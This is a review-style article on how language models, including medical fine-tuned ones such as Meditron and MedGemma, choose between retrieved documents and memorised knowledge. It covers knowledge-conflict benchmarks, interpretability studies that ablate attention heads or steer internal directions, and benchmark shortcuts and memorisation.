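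The same habit affects the two conditional failure rates. Zhang and colleagues report that 66.5% of Llama's wrong answers stayed wrong despite a correct page, compared with 38.3% of Meditron3-8B's. False pages turned 58.7% of Llama's right answers wrong, compared with 31.9% of Meditron's. Their figures for switched answers imply somewhat lower rates for false pages, 51.7% for Llama and 28.5% for Meditron. They call the failure to correct a wrong answer over-reliance on parametric knowledge. But correct pages also turned Llama's answer from right to wrong in 15.3% of all pairs, which is hard to reconcile with a model that relies on its memory.

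If Llama tends to answer yes whenever the prompt contains a page, that would explain both failures. When Llama was wrong without a page, it had nearly always answered yes when the right answer was no, and this tendency would keep those answers wrong once a page was added. Most false pages also support yes, so the tendency would turn many right answers wrong. Meditron3-8B's lower rates of both failures are therefore weaker evidence of good judgement than they seem.

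The 920 pairs share only 81 questions, so they are not independent tests either, and a few questions probably supply a large part of the set. Three of the ten most common source websites listed by Zhang and colleagues seem, from their names, to be about phones or electromagnetic fields. When given no page, each model produces only 81 answers, and each answer counts once for every pair that shares the question. Meditron3-8B's 4.5-point lead over Llama in that condition is about 41 pairs, which could come from a few questions. The researchers' significance tests treat every pair as independent, so their p-values are probably too small.

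### Gemma and MedGemma

MedGemma is a version of Google's general model Gemma 3 with further medical training. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) compared the 4-billion-parameter versions of the two models on MedQA, a set of 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In half of the runs, a search system added up to three passages to the prompt.

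| Model | Accuracy without passages | Accuracy with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.4 | 47.3 |
| MedGemma 4B | 53.3 | 51.4 |

Without passages, the medically trained MedGemma scored 6.8 points higher than the general model. With passages, its lead was 4.1 points, but the decrease could easily be due to chance. Adding passages did not significantly change either model's score.

More answers changed than these averages show. With the passages, Gemma went from wrong to right on 156 questions (23% of those it had got wrong) and from right to wrong on 145 (25% of those it had got right). For MedGemma, the figures were 124 (21%) and 148 (22%). Both models gave almost the same answers each time Buskila repeated a prompt, so random variation explains little of the change, although the wording of the prompts also differed slightly. The models were evidently not ignoring the passages. Medical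 training seems to have made the model very slightly less sensitive to context, if it had any effect.

Buskila concludes that, at this scale and on this benchmark, knowledge in the weights dominates knowledge in the context. The experiment doesn't quite support this, because the passages were explanations from a different set of medical exam questions, and Buskila didn't measure how often they contained what the model needed. A better search might have helped both models, or one more than the other.

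Ha, Favre and Portet (2026), in *MedMeta*, removed this uncertainty by supplying the right evidence directly. Their task was to write the conclusion of a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. The models worked either from the title alone or from abstracts, and three language models scored their conclusions from 0 to 5 against the published ones. These are the average scores over 81 meta-analyses:

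| What the model received | Gemma 27B | MedGemma 27B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The title, with step-by-step reasoning | 1.77 | 2.17 | 0.40 |
| Five retrieved abstracts per search | 2.37 | 2.68 | 0.31 |
| Ten retrieved abstracts per search | 2.31 | 2.46 | 0.15 |
| All the right abstracts | 2.58 | 2.72 | 0.14 |
| All the right abstracts, with their claims reversed | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

MedGemma's lead was significant with only the title (p = 0.004) and narrowly missed significance with all the right abstracts (p = 0.054). Ha and colleagues take this to mean that supplying the evidence largely cancels the benefit of medical training. But the evidence may only reduce that benefit, and they did not test whether the lead with the abstracts (0.14) was significantly smaller than the lead with only the title (0.40). When people with biomedical training scored 20 of the conclusions, neither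 lead was significant.

MedGemma led by 0.31 with five retrieved abstracts. The search system had to find the right abstracts among 25,000 and presumably missed some, so MedGemma may have filled the gaps from memory. But the lead halved with ten abstracts, so it could be noise.

Reversing the claims in the abstracts lowered both models' scores to about 1, well below their scores from the title alone, and medical training did not visibly reduce the effect.

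### Why the medical comparisons seem to disagree

In *HealthContradict*, medical training made little difference without documents and a large difference with them. In *MedMeta* it was the other way round.

How a medical model compares with its general counterpart depends largely on how well the general model uses documents. The worse the general model is at this, the more room the medical model has to do better. Gemma 27B gained 0.81 points from the right abstracts, while Llama 3.1 8B became less accurate with correct pages. If Llama had used correct pages as well as GPT-4o did, it would have been ahead of Meditron3-8B.

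The answer format probably matters too. Gemma and MedGemma wrote out their conclusions, as developers train chat models to do. A model that would have explained the evidence well can score poorly when a test gives it a long web page and takes a single word as its answer.

The tests also differ in how much extra knowledge can raise a model's score. A model can score 73.5% on *HealthContradict* without knowing anything about the questions, but it has to know something about the research to write the conclusion of a meta-analysis from its title.

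The results with false documents are easier to reconcile. Many of the *HealthContradict* questions concern familiar claims, so a model often has a stored answer that contradicts the false page. Ha and colleagues reversed every abstract, so the models had no correct evidence, and probably little relevant memory because the topics were fairly specialised. The reversed abstracts also misled much stronger general models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 1.01.

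The two Meditron models come from the same team, but they differ from their general counterparts in opposite ways when the text they are given is false. These comparisons show at most that medical training sometimes adds knowledge and sometimes changes how a model responds to documents, and that one effect doesn't predict the other.

### Finance and neuroscience

There is less evidence outside medicine. In *Expect the Unexpected*, Kamble, Russak and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on FailSafeQA, a set of 220 questions and writing tasks about the annual reports of US companies. Palmyra-Fin, the only finance model in the test, had the best overall score. The researchers work for Writer, the company that makes Palmyra-Fin.

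The robustness score is the share of tasks that a model handles acceptably in all five versions: the original, one with spelling mistakes, one cut down to search terms, one in lay language and one with scanning errors in the report. The grounding score is how often a model declines to answer when the report is missing or irrelevant.

| Model | Robustness | Grounding | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
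| Palmyra-Fin (finance) | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 32B (general) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| OpenAI o3-mini (general) | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

The combined score gives extra weight to grounding, which favours Palmyra-Fin. With equal weights, Qwen would lead by 0.82 to 0.81. Neither difference means much with only 220 tasks.

Kamble and colleagues did not include a matched general counterpart of Palmyra-Fin, so their results can't show what the financial training contributed. They also don't measure knowledge robustness. One of their example questions is why "the company" made more money in 2017, which nobody could answer from memory without knowing which company it was. A model that declines to answer has detected that the document is missing or wrong, which is valuable, but it hasn't used any financial knowledge from memory.

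An older neuroscience experiment tested what happens when context is removed. Luo, Sun and Love (2024), in *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, trained versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers. The models had to tell a real abstract from a copy with an altered result, such as activity increasing instead of decreasing. The researchers counted the abstract with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. The best versions with 124 million parameters were correct about 63% of the time, on par with human experts.

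The models did worse when the researchers gave them only the sentences with the altered results, without the background and methods. Luo and colleagues see this as strong evidence that the models combine information from across the abstract. It is a reasonable sign that the models use context, but reducing an abstract to single sentences also removes other findings that might have given the altered one away. Luo and colleagues ran this comparison only on models trained on neuroscience, so it doesn't show that such training made GPT-2 use context more.

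### When following the document is the error

The *HealthContradict* prompts instructed the models to answer from the given context, so a model that always followed this instruction would score 0% with false pages. Meditron3-8B's score of 60.8% shows robustness if the goal is a true answer, but it counts as a failure to follow instructions if the model is meant to report what the page says.

Mo and colleagues faced the same ambiguity in MedCounterFact, a set of clinical trials they altered by replacing the real treatments with others such as bowling balls and poisons. They built it from 203 questions based on Cochrane reviews and tried several ways to get models to doubt the evidence. In one, they told the models to be sceptical and to answer "uncertain" if the evidence seemed implausible. Even then, no model's rate of "uncertain" answers rose by more than 13 percentage points on average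 when the absurd treatments replaced the real ones. Adding a warning from another model, or showing a model the answer it gave before seeing the evidence, helped only slightly.

Their nine models included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both since superseded, and one medical model, HuatuoGPT-o1-7B. HuatuoGPT, a version of Qwen2.5 7B trained to reason about medical problems, was no more sensitive to the absurd treatments than the general models. After reading its reasoning, the researchers suspect that the training made it interpret evidence better but also rely on it more. The results cover only one medical model because the two others they tried either could not fit the evidence in the prompt or did not follow the instructions consistently.

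The researchers observed the document's influence inside one model, Qwen2.5 7B, by tracking how it represented the word "toaster" as the word recurred in an altered trial report. After about six mentions, the representation looked like that of a medical treatment. This did not happen when they scattered the word through random sentences from other trials.

Models can also give such answers without being shown bad documents. Mo and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini, with no evidence in the prompt, whether the nerve agent sarin improved patients' health more than support for managing their own condition. It answered that the two had the same effect and described trial results as evidence. It had apparently answered a more typical question instead of the one in the prompt.

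In law, following the document is often the whole task. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, wrote 1,127 questions about how European Union laws affect one another, such as whether one act repeals another or extends its validity. They compared seven general models on these questions and on MedQA, with no text, with correct text and with misleading text. The results for the two strongest models were:

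| Model | Questions | No text | Correct text | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EU law | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | MedQA | 86.9 | 89.7 | 18.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | EU law | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | MedQA | 84.1 | 86.4 | 54.8 |

Correct text added 27.0 and 29.9 points in law but only 2.8 and 2.3 in medicine. The models had less room to improve in medicine, but this explains only part of the difference, because correct text removed 92% of Gemini's errors in law and 21% in medicine.

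Part of the contrast comes from the test design. A language model wrote the legal questions from pairs of EU acts, and the tested models received those same acts. For the medical questions, which came from existing exams, another language model generated background passages. Those passages may have been less useful than the acts, so the comparison doesn't show that medicine in general depends less on documents.

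On the legal questions, six of the seven models scored below the 25% expected from guessing when given misleading text. Molfetta and colleagues describe this as sycophancy towards authority and report that larger models were more prone to it. Larger models may just be better at using the text they are given. Llama 3.1 8B, which lost the least from misleading legal text, also gained the least from correct text.

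The prompt allowed the models to disregard misleading text, but they often could not recognise it. Some of the alterations changed the date a law took effect. A model that has not memorised the date cannot check it, and most lawyers could not either without the original text. The medical alterations sometimes changed symptoms or test results, which a careful reader could compare with the patient described in the question. This may be how GPT-OSS 120B still got 54.8% right, although Gemini did not do as well.

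A model is therefore most clearly wrong to follow a document when the model had some reason to doubt it. If a regulation is sound except for an altered date, the fault lies with whoever supplied the text. The problem with a trial of sarin, however, is clear without medical training.

Domain training should matter most for claims between these extremes, which look plausible to a layperson but wrong to a specialist. One example is a dose that is safe for most adults but dangerous for someone with kidney failure. None of these comparisons isolates such claims. *HealthContradict* comes closest, but Llama 3.1 8B could answer 77.9% of its items with no page and no medical training, so spotting most of its false pages doesn't require a specialist.

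## What the model's internal parts show

Comparing a medical model's answers with those of its general counterpart can show whether it follows documents more or less often than the general model, but not what fine-tuning changed inside it. Fine-tuning may have created new mechanisms for choosing between memory and context, or adjusted ones the general model already had. To find out, researchers switch off parts of a model and see whether its answers change.

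### Attention heads and ablation

A model has many attention heads (GPT-2 XL has 1,200), which carry information from some words of a text to others. When a prompt ends with "The capital of France is", one head may carry information from "France" to the point where the model produces its answer, while another may carry the name of a city mentioned earlier in the prompt.

Researchers ablate a head, or remove its contribution, by replacing its output with zeros or, more gently, with its average output over many prompts. If the model then gives the document's answer less often, the head helped produce that answer. Ablation gives better evidence than measuring where a head attends, because a head can attend to a document without affecting the answer.

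In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave models false statements, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and then asked for the capital. In the later layers, some heads (memory heads) supplied the answer the model had learned, and others (context heads) supplied the one in the prompt. Across eight models, switching off context heads raised the average share of answers from memory from 49.7% to 93.7%, and switching off memory heads raised the average share from context from 50.3% to 88.8%.

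Attention heads do not always divide neatly into those that favor memory and those that favor the context, because a head's role can depend on the prompt. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) gave Gemma 2B a false claim in a single sentence and identified the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the context's answer. When the claim was a coherent passage, removing two of the four lowered that probability instead.

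Models seem to use partly different components to read a document and to recall a fact. Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, replaced a few unusually large values inside attention modules with averages. Before the change, Llama 3 8B always found a code hidden in meaningless text. Afterward, it found the code at most 9% of the time, while its accuracy on facts about cities fell only from 99.4% to 88.2%. But the change may have damaged more than reading. When the model had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, its accuracy fell to 11.0%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model had probably stopped answering in the expected form.

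### The same heads before and after tuning

In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) asked whether instruction tuning shifts the choice between context and memory to new heads (rewiring) or turns the existing ones up or down (gating). They compared three base models with the developers' own instruction-tuned versions, using 764 facts for Llama and Qwen and 870 for Gemma. Most facts were about which sport an athlete plays.

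They presented each false fact in two ways. The terse version was one sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", followed by the same sentence with the last word missing. The coherent version was a passage with made-up evidence, such as Messi's career in the NBA. These are the context-following rates:

| Model | Terse claim, base | Terse claim, tuned | Coherent passage, base | Coherent passage, tuned |
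|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

With terse claims, tuning lowered the rate of context use by 41 to 50 points. In Gemma, answers that matched neither source rose from 0 to 48, so most of the answers that no longer followed the text must have come from memory. Chat templates cannot explain the drop, because both versions of each model received the same text without a template. The researchers tested only the base and finished models, so they could not have seen whether context use rose before it fell during tuning.

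To rank the heads, they estimated how far a small change in each head's output would move the model from one answer towards the other. With terse claims, eight or nine of the ten most important heads in each base model were also in the top ten after tuning, and with coherent passages, eight to ten were. Two random sets of ten would usually have no heads in common, but a tuned model starts as a copy of its base model, so we should expect a large overlap unless tuning changes a great deal.

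The connections between components changed more. After tuning, 38 of the base model's 50 most important connections were still in the top 50 in Llama, 35 in Gemma and 28 in Qwen. Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning gated the heads in all three families, but they leave open how much it changed the connections in Qwen and Gemma.

They then ablated the five most important context heads in each model, and separately the five most important memory heads. Damaging any late part of a model might disturb its answers, so as a control they also ablated ten random sets of five heads from the same upper half of the network. The last three columns show the change in the context-following rate, in points:

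| Model | Rate before ablation | Context heads removed | Random heads removed in their place (average) | Memory heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 67.5 | −31 | 0 | +8 |
| Llama, tuned | 26.3 | −10 | −1 | +4 |
| Qwen, base | 64.5 | −41 | −3 | +20 |
| Qwen, tuned | 22.0 | −12 | +2 | +15 |
| Gemma, base | 87.0 | −83 | 0 | +10 |
| Gemma, tuned | 36.9 | −34 | 0 | +25 |

In all six models, removing the context heads had a larger effect than removing any of the random sets of heads. The same was true of the memory heads in Qwen and Gemma, but not in Llama.

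When the tuned models followed the context, they depended on a handful of context heads almost as heavily as the base models had. As a share of the starting rate of following the context, the losses before and after tuning were 46% and 38% for Llama, 64% and 55% for Qwen, and 95% and 92% for Gemma. The heads seem to matter much less after tuning largely because the tuned models followed the context less often to begin with.

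### Lost attention or sensible doubt

After tuning, the models followed terse claims less often. Pandere and colleagues think it more likely that the models learned to reject claims that come without support than that they learned to neglect their context. The tuned models still followed at least 88% of the coherent passages, which is strong evidence against general neglect.

It is harder to show that the model's doubt is sensible, because the coherent passages differed from the terse prompts in more than the amount of apparent evidence. The passages also repeated the false answer three to five times and put a question before the sentence to complete, while the terse prompts stated the false answer once and asked no question.

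Such details can matter a great deal. In experiments with false capitals, Fouilhé and colleagues found that stating the claim twice instead of once was enough to make every Pythia model follow it at least 85% of the time. When a question came after the false claim, Qwen3-14B never gave the true capital. When an unfinished sentence came after it, the model gave the true capital 71% of the time. Even irrelevant text can have a large effect. Pythia 2.8B followed 29% of the false claims, but 93% when a paragraph about plant cells separated the claim from the question. The paragraph offered no evidence for the claim. (In other model families, it often had the opposite effect.)

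Tuning can move models towards memory or away from it. Using facts from the same collection as Pandere and colleagues, Fouilhé and colleagues found that post-training, the developers' training after pretraining, made Qwen3 models less likely to answer from memory, by 12.7 points on average. It made the Instruct versions of Ministral 3 more likely to do so, by 20.9 points.

There is better evidence that tuned models respond to how well supported a claim sounds. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) kept each false claim the same and changed only how authoritative it sounded. For example, they stated that grass is "definitely purple" in one version and presented this as an unverified rumour in another. The tuned Qwen2.5-7B followed 90% of the confident claims and 14% of the rumours. Discounting a rumour is sensible, but the word "definitely"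 adds no evidence. The researchers tested no base models, so they can't say whether tuning produced this behaviour.

A fairer test of whether a model doubts claims sensibly would vary only the evidence, keeping the format and the number of repetitions fixed. It would also include brief claims that correct the model's errors, because Pandere and colleagues tested only false claims.

### A single direction for context or memory

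In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for one internal setting that controls whether a model answers from memory or from the text it is given. At each layer, a model's internal state is a list of thousands of numbers, and a direction is a pattern of change across that list.

They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on false passages, telling it each time either to use only the passage or to ignore it. When they swapped the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 between the two kinds of prompt, the model switched sources. They then trained a direction at layer 16 to cause the same switch and used it to edit the internal state:

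h′ = h − (u · h)u + cu

Here h is the state before the edit, h′ is the state after it, u is the unit-length direction and c is the chosen setting. The edit replaces the state's component along u with c. Setting c to 6 steers the model towards the context, and setting it to −6 steers it towards memory.

The researchers counted a question as correct only if the model gave the passage's answer when steered one way and its own answer when steered the other. The fine-tuned model scored 95% with written instructions and 83% with the direction alone. The same direction also worked in the original instruct model, which scored 73% despite never having trained on the task. This fits with gating, since tuning seems to have used something already present. The base model scored 0% without worked examples in the prompt, but with ten examples it did better than the steered fine-tuned model.

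A model may not use a direction when left alone, even if steering along it changes the model's behaviour. Shih and colleagues tested whether models use directions related to authority. They took the values that arose naturally along these directions in confident prompts and put them into the matching rumour prompts, and vice versa. They report that this closed 68% of the gap in context-following in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo. But these figures add the effects of both swaps, so a complete exchange would score 200%. On average, each swap moved the rate by 34%, 28% and 15% of the gap in the three models. Swapping values along random directions had almost no effect, so the models seem to use the authority directions, though much of the choice between context and memory depends on something else.

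The directions also transferred poorly between topics. On questions about what objects are made of, directions learned from questions about colours were about 15% as effective as those learned from the materials questions. Minder and colleagues transferred their direction to other datasets more successfully, but found that steering towards the context worked best when the model could copy the answer from it. A doctor applying a guideline to a patient often needs an answer that the guideline doesn't state word for word.

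### Entropy neurons

Neurons are small units inside the feed-forward modules. Entropy neurons, found in the last layer, change how confident a model is overall but barely affect which words it ranks highest. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that in GPT-2 Small, these neurons became much more active when a text began to repeat itself, and seemed to restrain the confidence that copying produces. When the researchers held these neurons at their earlier average activity, the model's uncertainty fell by up to 70%.

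Entropy neurons might discourage a model from copying a document's answer. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested this with prompts that placed Paris in Italy. They ablated 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, and compared the results with ablating 100 random sets of neurons. Of the answers that had matched neither the model's memory nor the context, 2.5% switched to the context's answer, against 0.3% for the random sets. Of the answers from memory, only 0.4% switched, against 0.2% for the random sets.

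Tighidet and colleagues describe the role of these neurons as significant. In Phi-1.5, their effect was statistically distinguishable from chance, but almost none of the answers from memory changed. In Llama 3 8B, 6.2% of the "neither" answers switched to answers from the context. The results for Mistral 7B and Pythia 1.4B differed less clearly from those for the random sets.

Entropy neurons may matter more for judging a model's confidence. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *INTRYGUE*, studied models that answered questions about passages. Ablating five copying heads made correct answers less likely and the entropy neurons less active. Copying from a document thus helps a model find the right answer but also activates neurons that lower its confidence, so a low-confidence answer is poor evidence that the model ignored the document.

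### What medical training changes

Two studies looked inside medical models, although neither tested what happens when a document contradicts memory. Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, subtracted the weights of base models from those of their medical versions. They then measured how much of each change lay along directions that were already strong in the base model:

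Alignment = size of the change along existing directions / size of the whole change

In a medical model built on Llama 3 8B, alignment was between 0.75 and 0.97 for the attention weights but only 0.28 for two of the three sets of feed-forward weights. The researchers conclude that medical training mostly amplifies what attention already does and adds new knowledge in the feed-forward modules. Models for coding and mathematics showed the same pattern.

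The measure may exaggerate this contrast. The two low-scoring sets of weights have several times as many outputs as inputs, so the original weights can't cover most of the possible directions, and even a random change would score fairly low. The third set, which scored 0.98, has more inputs than outputs.

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) used ablation to compare Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama 3.1 8B. When the models had to choose the right definition of a medical term, the same four components contributed most in both. Removing either model's own top 20 components reduced it to guessing, and removing the other model's top components had a similar effect.

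In a second task, the models had to say whether a term in a patient's notes was jargon. UltraMedical scored 53.1%, against 58.8% for the general model, and it often classed ordinary words such as "tablet" as jargon. When Keng and Sun adjusted the weight of each component, cutting the contribution of two that favoured the answer "jargon" to almost nothing, UltraMedical's score rose to 56.1%. Here too, training seems to have strengthened existing components, in this case too much. But the method measures only each component's direct contribution to the answer, so it would miss changes in how components influence one another.

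These results make gating plausible for domain models, but the main evidence comes from general instruction tuning in models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and covers only single-token answers. That restriction removed every question about book authors and company founders, and it would exclude many medical answers, such as a dose with its unit.

Researchers could test gating in a medical model by finding the context heads in Llama 3.1 8B and switching off the same heads in Meditron3-8B while it reads the web pages from *HealthContradict*. If medical training only turned existing heads up or down, switching off the context heads should greatly reduce the pages' influence on Meditron's answers, while switching off random heads should make little difference.

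## When the benchmark makes a model look robust

A model can keep its score on corrupted text because the test questions are easy to answer without reading the text properly. This problem is older than today's chat models. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, fine-tuned BERT, a small model with 110 million parameters, separately on five sets of questions about passages. They then shuffled the sentences of the test passages. The scores give partial credit for answers that overlap with the right one:

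| Question set | Original passages | Shuffled sentences |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 70.5 |
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 64.5 |
| NewsQA | 60.1 | 48.2 |
| TriviaQA | 58.7 | 38.7 |
| QuAC | 33.3 | 32.4 |

The SQuAD model kept 93% of its score. Even in a shuffled passage, a model can find the sentence that shares the most words with the question. The models did answer more questions correctly when the question and the passage shared more words.

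Often the models didn't need most of the question either. The Natural Questions model still scored 50.3 when given only the first word of each question. If that word is "who", the answer is probably a person, and a short passage may name only one or two. A crude program that picked the first person, date or place in the passage, depending on the question's first word, got over 40% of the model's score on four of the five sets.

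### Inference without nouns

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis asked whether large language models also keep their scores on damaged text and, if so, whether this is because the test questions were in their pretraining data. In their main tasks, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither.

For MNLI, one of their benchmarks, crowd workers wrote hypotheses to fit a requested label, and people asked for a contradiction often just add a "not". *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) gives an example from a similar dataset, in which the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock and the contradiction is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Removing the nouns leaves "A is not taking for any of her", which is meaningless but still contains the "not". For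 another benchmark, ANLI, annotators had to write hypotheses that fooled strong models, which left fewer such clues to the label.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed all the nouns from both benchmarks. These are the shares of above-chance performance that survived:

| System | MNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned on these tasks) | 72 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 |
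| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons before answering) | 43 | 38 |

The systems that answer directly kept 36% to 72% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Testing them only on MNLI would have made them look fairly robust. Size made little difference, since the two OLMo models, trained on the same data, got similar results. Grok was the exception, perhaps because it reasons before answering, but the researchers tested only one such model, on 400 items per task.

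### Correcting for answer habits

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's result depends heavily on the correction for answer habits. The model gave its most frequent answer to 52% of the intact MNLI items and to 87% of those without nouns. Without the correction, it kept only 22% of its above-chance performance.

The correction takes each answer's score on an item and subtracts that answer's average score across all items. Suppose that, with the nouns removed, a model gives "neutral" an average score of 0.70, "contradiction" 0.20 and "entailment" 0.10. For one item the scores are 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. "Neutral" still has the highest score, but only "contradiction" is above its average, so the corrected answer is "contradiction".

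The correction raised DeepSeek's retention from 22% to 49%. DeepSeek's tendency to repeat one answer had made it look less robust than it was, whereas in *HealthContradict* a tendency to answer "no" could make a model look more robust. The higher figure reflects what DeepSeek could still tell apart, but a user would see the same answer 87% of the time. Mistral and Grok provided no answer scores, so their results could not be corrected, and the 36% at the bottom of the MNLI range may be too low.

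### Memorisation or shortcuts

If memorisation explained the high retention on MNLI, models should show more signs of having seen MNLI than ANLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for such signs in three ways.

They hid a word in each item and asked Qwen to fill it in. In tasks with two sentences, Qwen often succeeded by copying the word from the other sentence. When they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, Qwen recovered 29% of them on MNLI and between 27% and 34% on the three rounds of ANLI. They also measured the probability two models assigned to the least likely words in each item. By this measure, the first two rounds of ANLI looked the most familiar to OLMo 3 32B, but Qwen showed no such pattern.

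Finally, they searched the public pretraining data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, for 13-word runs from the test items. They found the Wikipedia premises of over 70% of the items in the first two rounds of ANLI, but the premises of only 21% of the MNLI items. The data therefore contained more of the text on which the models did worse.

Items whose premises appeared in the data also lost about as much accuracy as the others. Seven of 80 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about four. But a premise can appear in the data without the rest of the test item and its answer. Too few of the hypotheses appeared there to test the effect of exposure to complete items, and the search would have missed reworded copies.

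The evidence for shortcuts is more direct. The researchers trained a simple classifier to guess the answer from the hypothesis alone. It got 54.3% right on MNLI, where blind guessing gives 33%, and 42% to 43% on ANLI. They called the items it got right easy and the rest hard. OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on easy items than on hard ones when they removed the nouns, and 18.1 points less when they removed the premise.

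They then kept only the nouns and verbs, which removes words such as "not", "no" and "never". The two OLMo models and Qwen now lost more on the easy items, by 2.3 to 4.4 points. Restoring the adverbs, which include "not" and "never", raised retention in the four open models by 19 to 24 points on MNLI but by only 1 to 5 points on ANLI.

On MNLI itself, only Qwen and the OLMo models showed a clear difference between easy and hard items. GPT-4o even lost 9.2 points more on the easy items when the nouns were missing. Memorisation therefore remained a possible explanation for the commercial models' results, because outsiders cannot search their training data.

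To rule it out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368 new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models that they did not test wrote most of the hypotheses, 168 in the style of MNLI and 148 without its best-known cues. The other 52 items pair sentences from earlier and later versions of the same articles. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items, and the researchers kept those where the volunteers agreed with the intended answer.

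With nouns removed, all eight language models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on the cue-free ones (37% to 57%). With only nouns and verbs left, all seven models tested this way kept more on the cue-free items. No model could have memorised any of these items, so the MNLI-style items' advantage without nouns must come from how the items were written.

The size of the effect is less certain. The gap without nouns was 25 points for Qwen but only 4 for DeepSeek. The new MNLI-style items also had stronger cues than MNLI, since the classifier got 65.5% of them right. Even on the cue-free items, the models kept far more accuracy than on ANLI, so shortcuts can't explain the whole contrast between the two benchmarks. ANLI is also much harder, and a model may be able to lose more information on an easy item before it gets the answer wrong.

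### Biomedical questions without the evidence

On BioASQ, models also did well without the evidence, but most likely because they already knew the biomedical facts. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took 1,519 of its yes-or-no questions and changed only the evidence passages. With no passage at all, five models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, compared with 26% to 51% on MNLI without the premise. (Performance here means how well the models' probabilities separated yes questions from no questions, a measure chosen because most models drifted towards "yes" as the evidence got worse.) The questions didn't give the answers away. On recent test sets, a classifier that saw only the question got 64.5% right, slightly less than always giving the more common answer. The researchers also found no sign of memorised items, but they checked this on BioASQ questions with short factual answers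 because there were too few yes-or-no questions per year.

A medical model could therefore pass such a test without reading the evidence. GPT-4o kept 92% of its above-chance performance when the passages contained only nouns and verbs, which sounds like impressive reading of damaged text. But it kept 89% with no passages. A more useful score starts from what the model can do unaided:

Benefit kept = 100 × (damaged evidence − no evidence) / (clean evidence − no evidence)

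By this measure, damaged passages kept only 23% of the benefit of clean ones for GPT-4o. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −14% to 50%, because clean passages raised the model's score by only five points. A medical model that could answer more of the questions unaided would leave even less room to measure how well it uses the passages, so its developers would need questions it cannot answer without them.

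Questions that require a document are hard to write. *CareMedEval dataset* (Bonzi, Guiggi and colleagues, 2025) collects 534 questions from French medical exams that ask students to appraise a research article. An answer counts as correct only if it includes every right option and no wrong ones. GPT-4.1 scored 49% with the full article. Removing the article lowered the models' scores by 5 to 15 points, so GPT-4.1 must still have scored at least 34% without it, compared with about 3% for random guessing.

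The 37 articles are available online, and Bonzi and colleagues warn that models may have seen them in training, which could inflate the scores, particularly when a model is given the full article. But remembering an article should help a model most when it isn't given the article. The test would then understate how much the article helps a model that didn't see it in training.

Medical benchmarks can contain shortcuts too, even when doctors write them. In MedNLI, physicians wrote hypotheses about sentences from patients' notes. *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain* (2018) reports that a classifier that never saw the notes scored 61.9 on MedNLI, against 53.9 on MNLI. Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, found that contradictory hypotheses often contained a negation or said the patient was healthy. A medical model fine-tuned on such items could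 learn these wording patterns and keep much of its score when the notes are missing.

### Memorised questions

When a model has memorised a test question together with its answer, corrupting the document may make no difference. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications*, looked for signs of memorised questions in medical models. They took exam questions that the models had trained on, removed one of the four options and asked each model to supply another. These are the percentages of missing options that the models reproduced exactly:

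| Model | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (general) | 6.5 | 14.2 |
| Med-Llama-3 8B (medical, fine-tuned on the questions) | 15.0 | 18.1 |
| gpt-oss-20B (general) | 14.2 | 11.3 |
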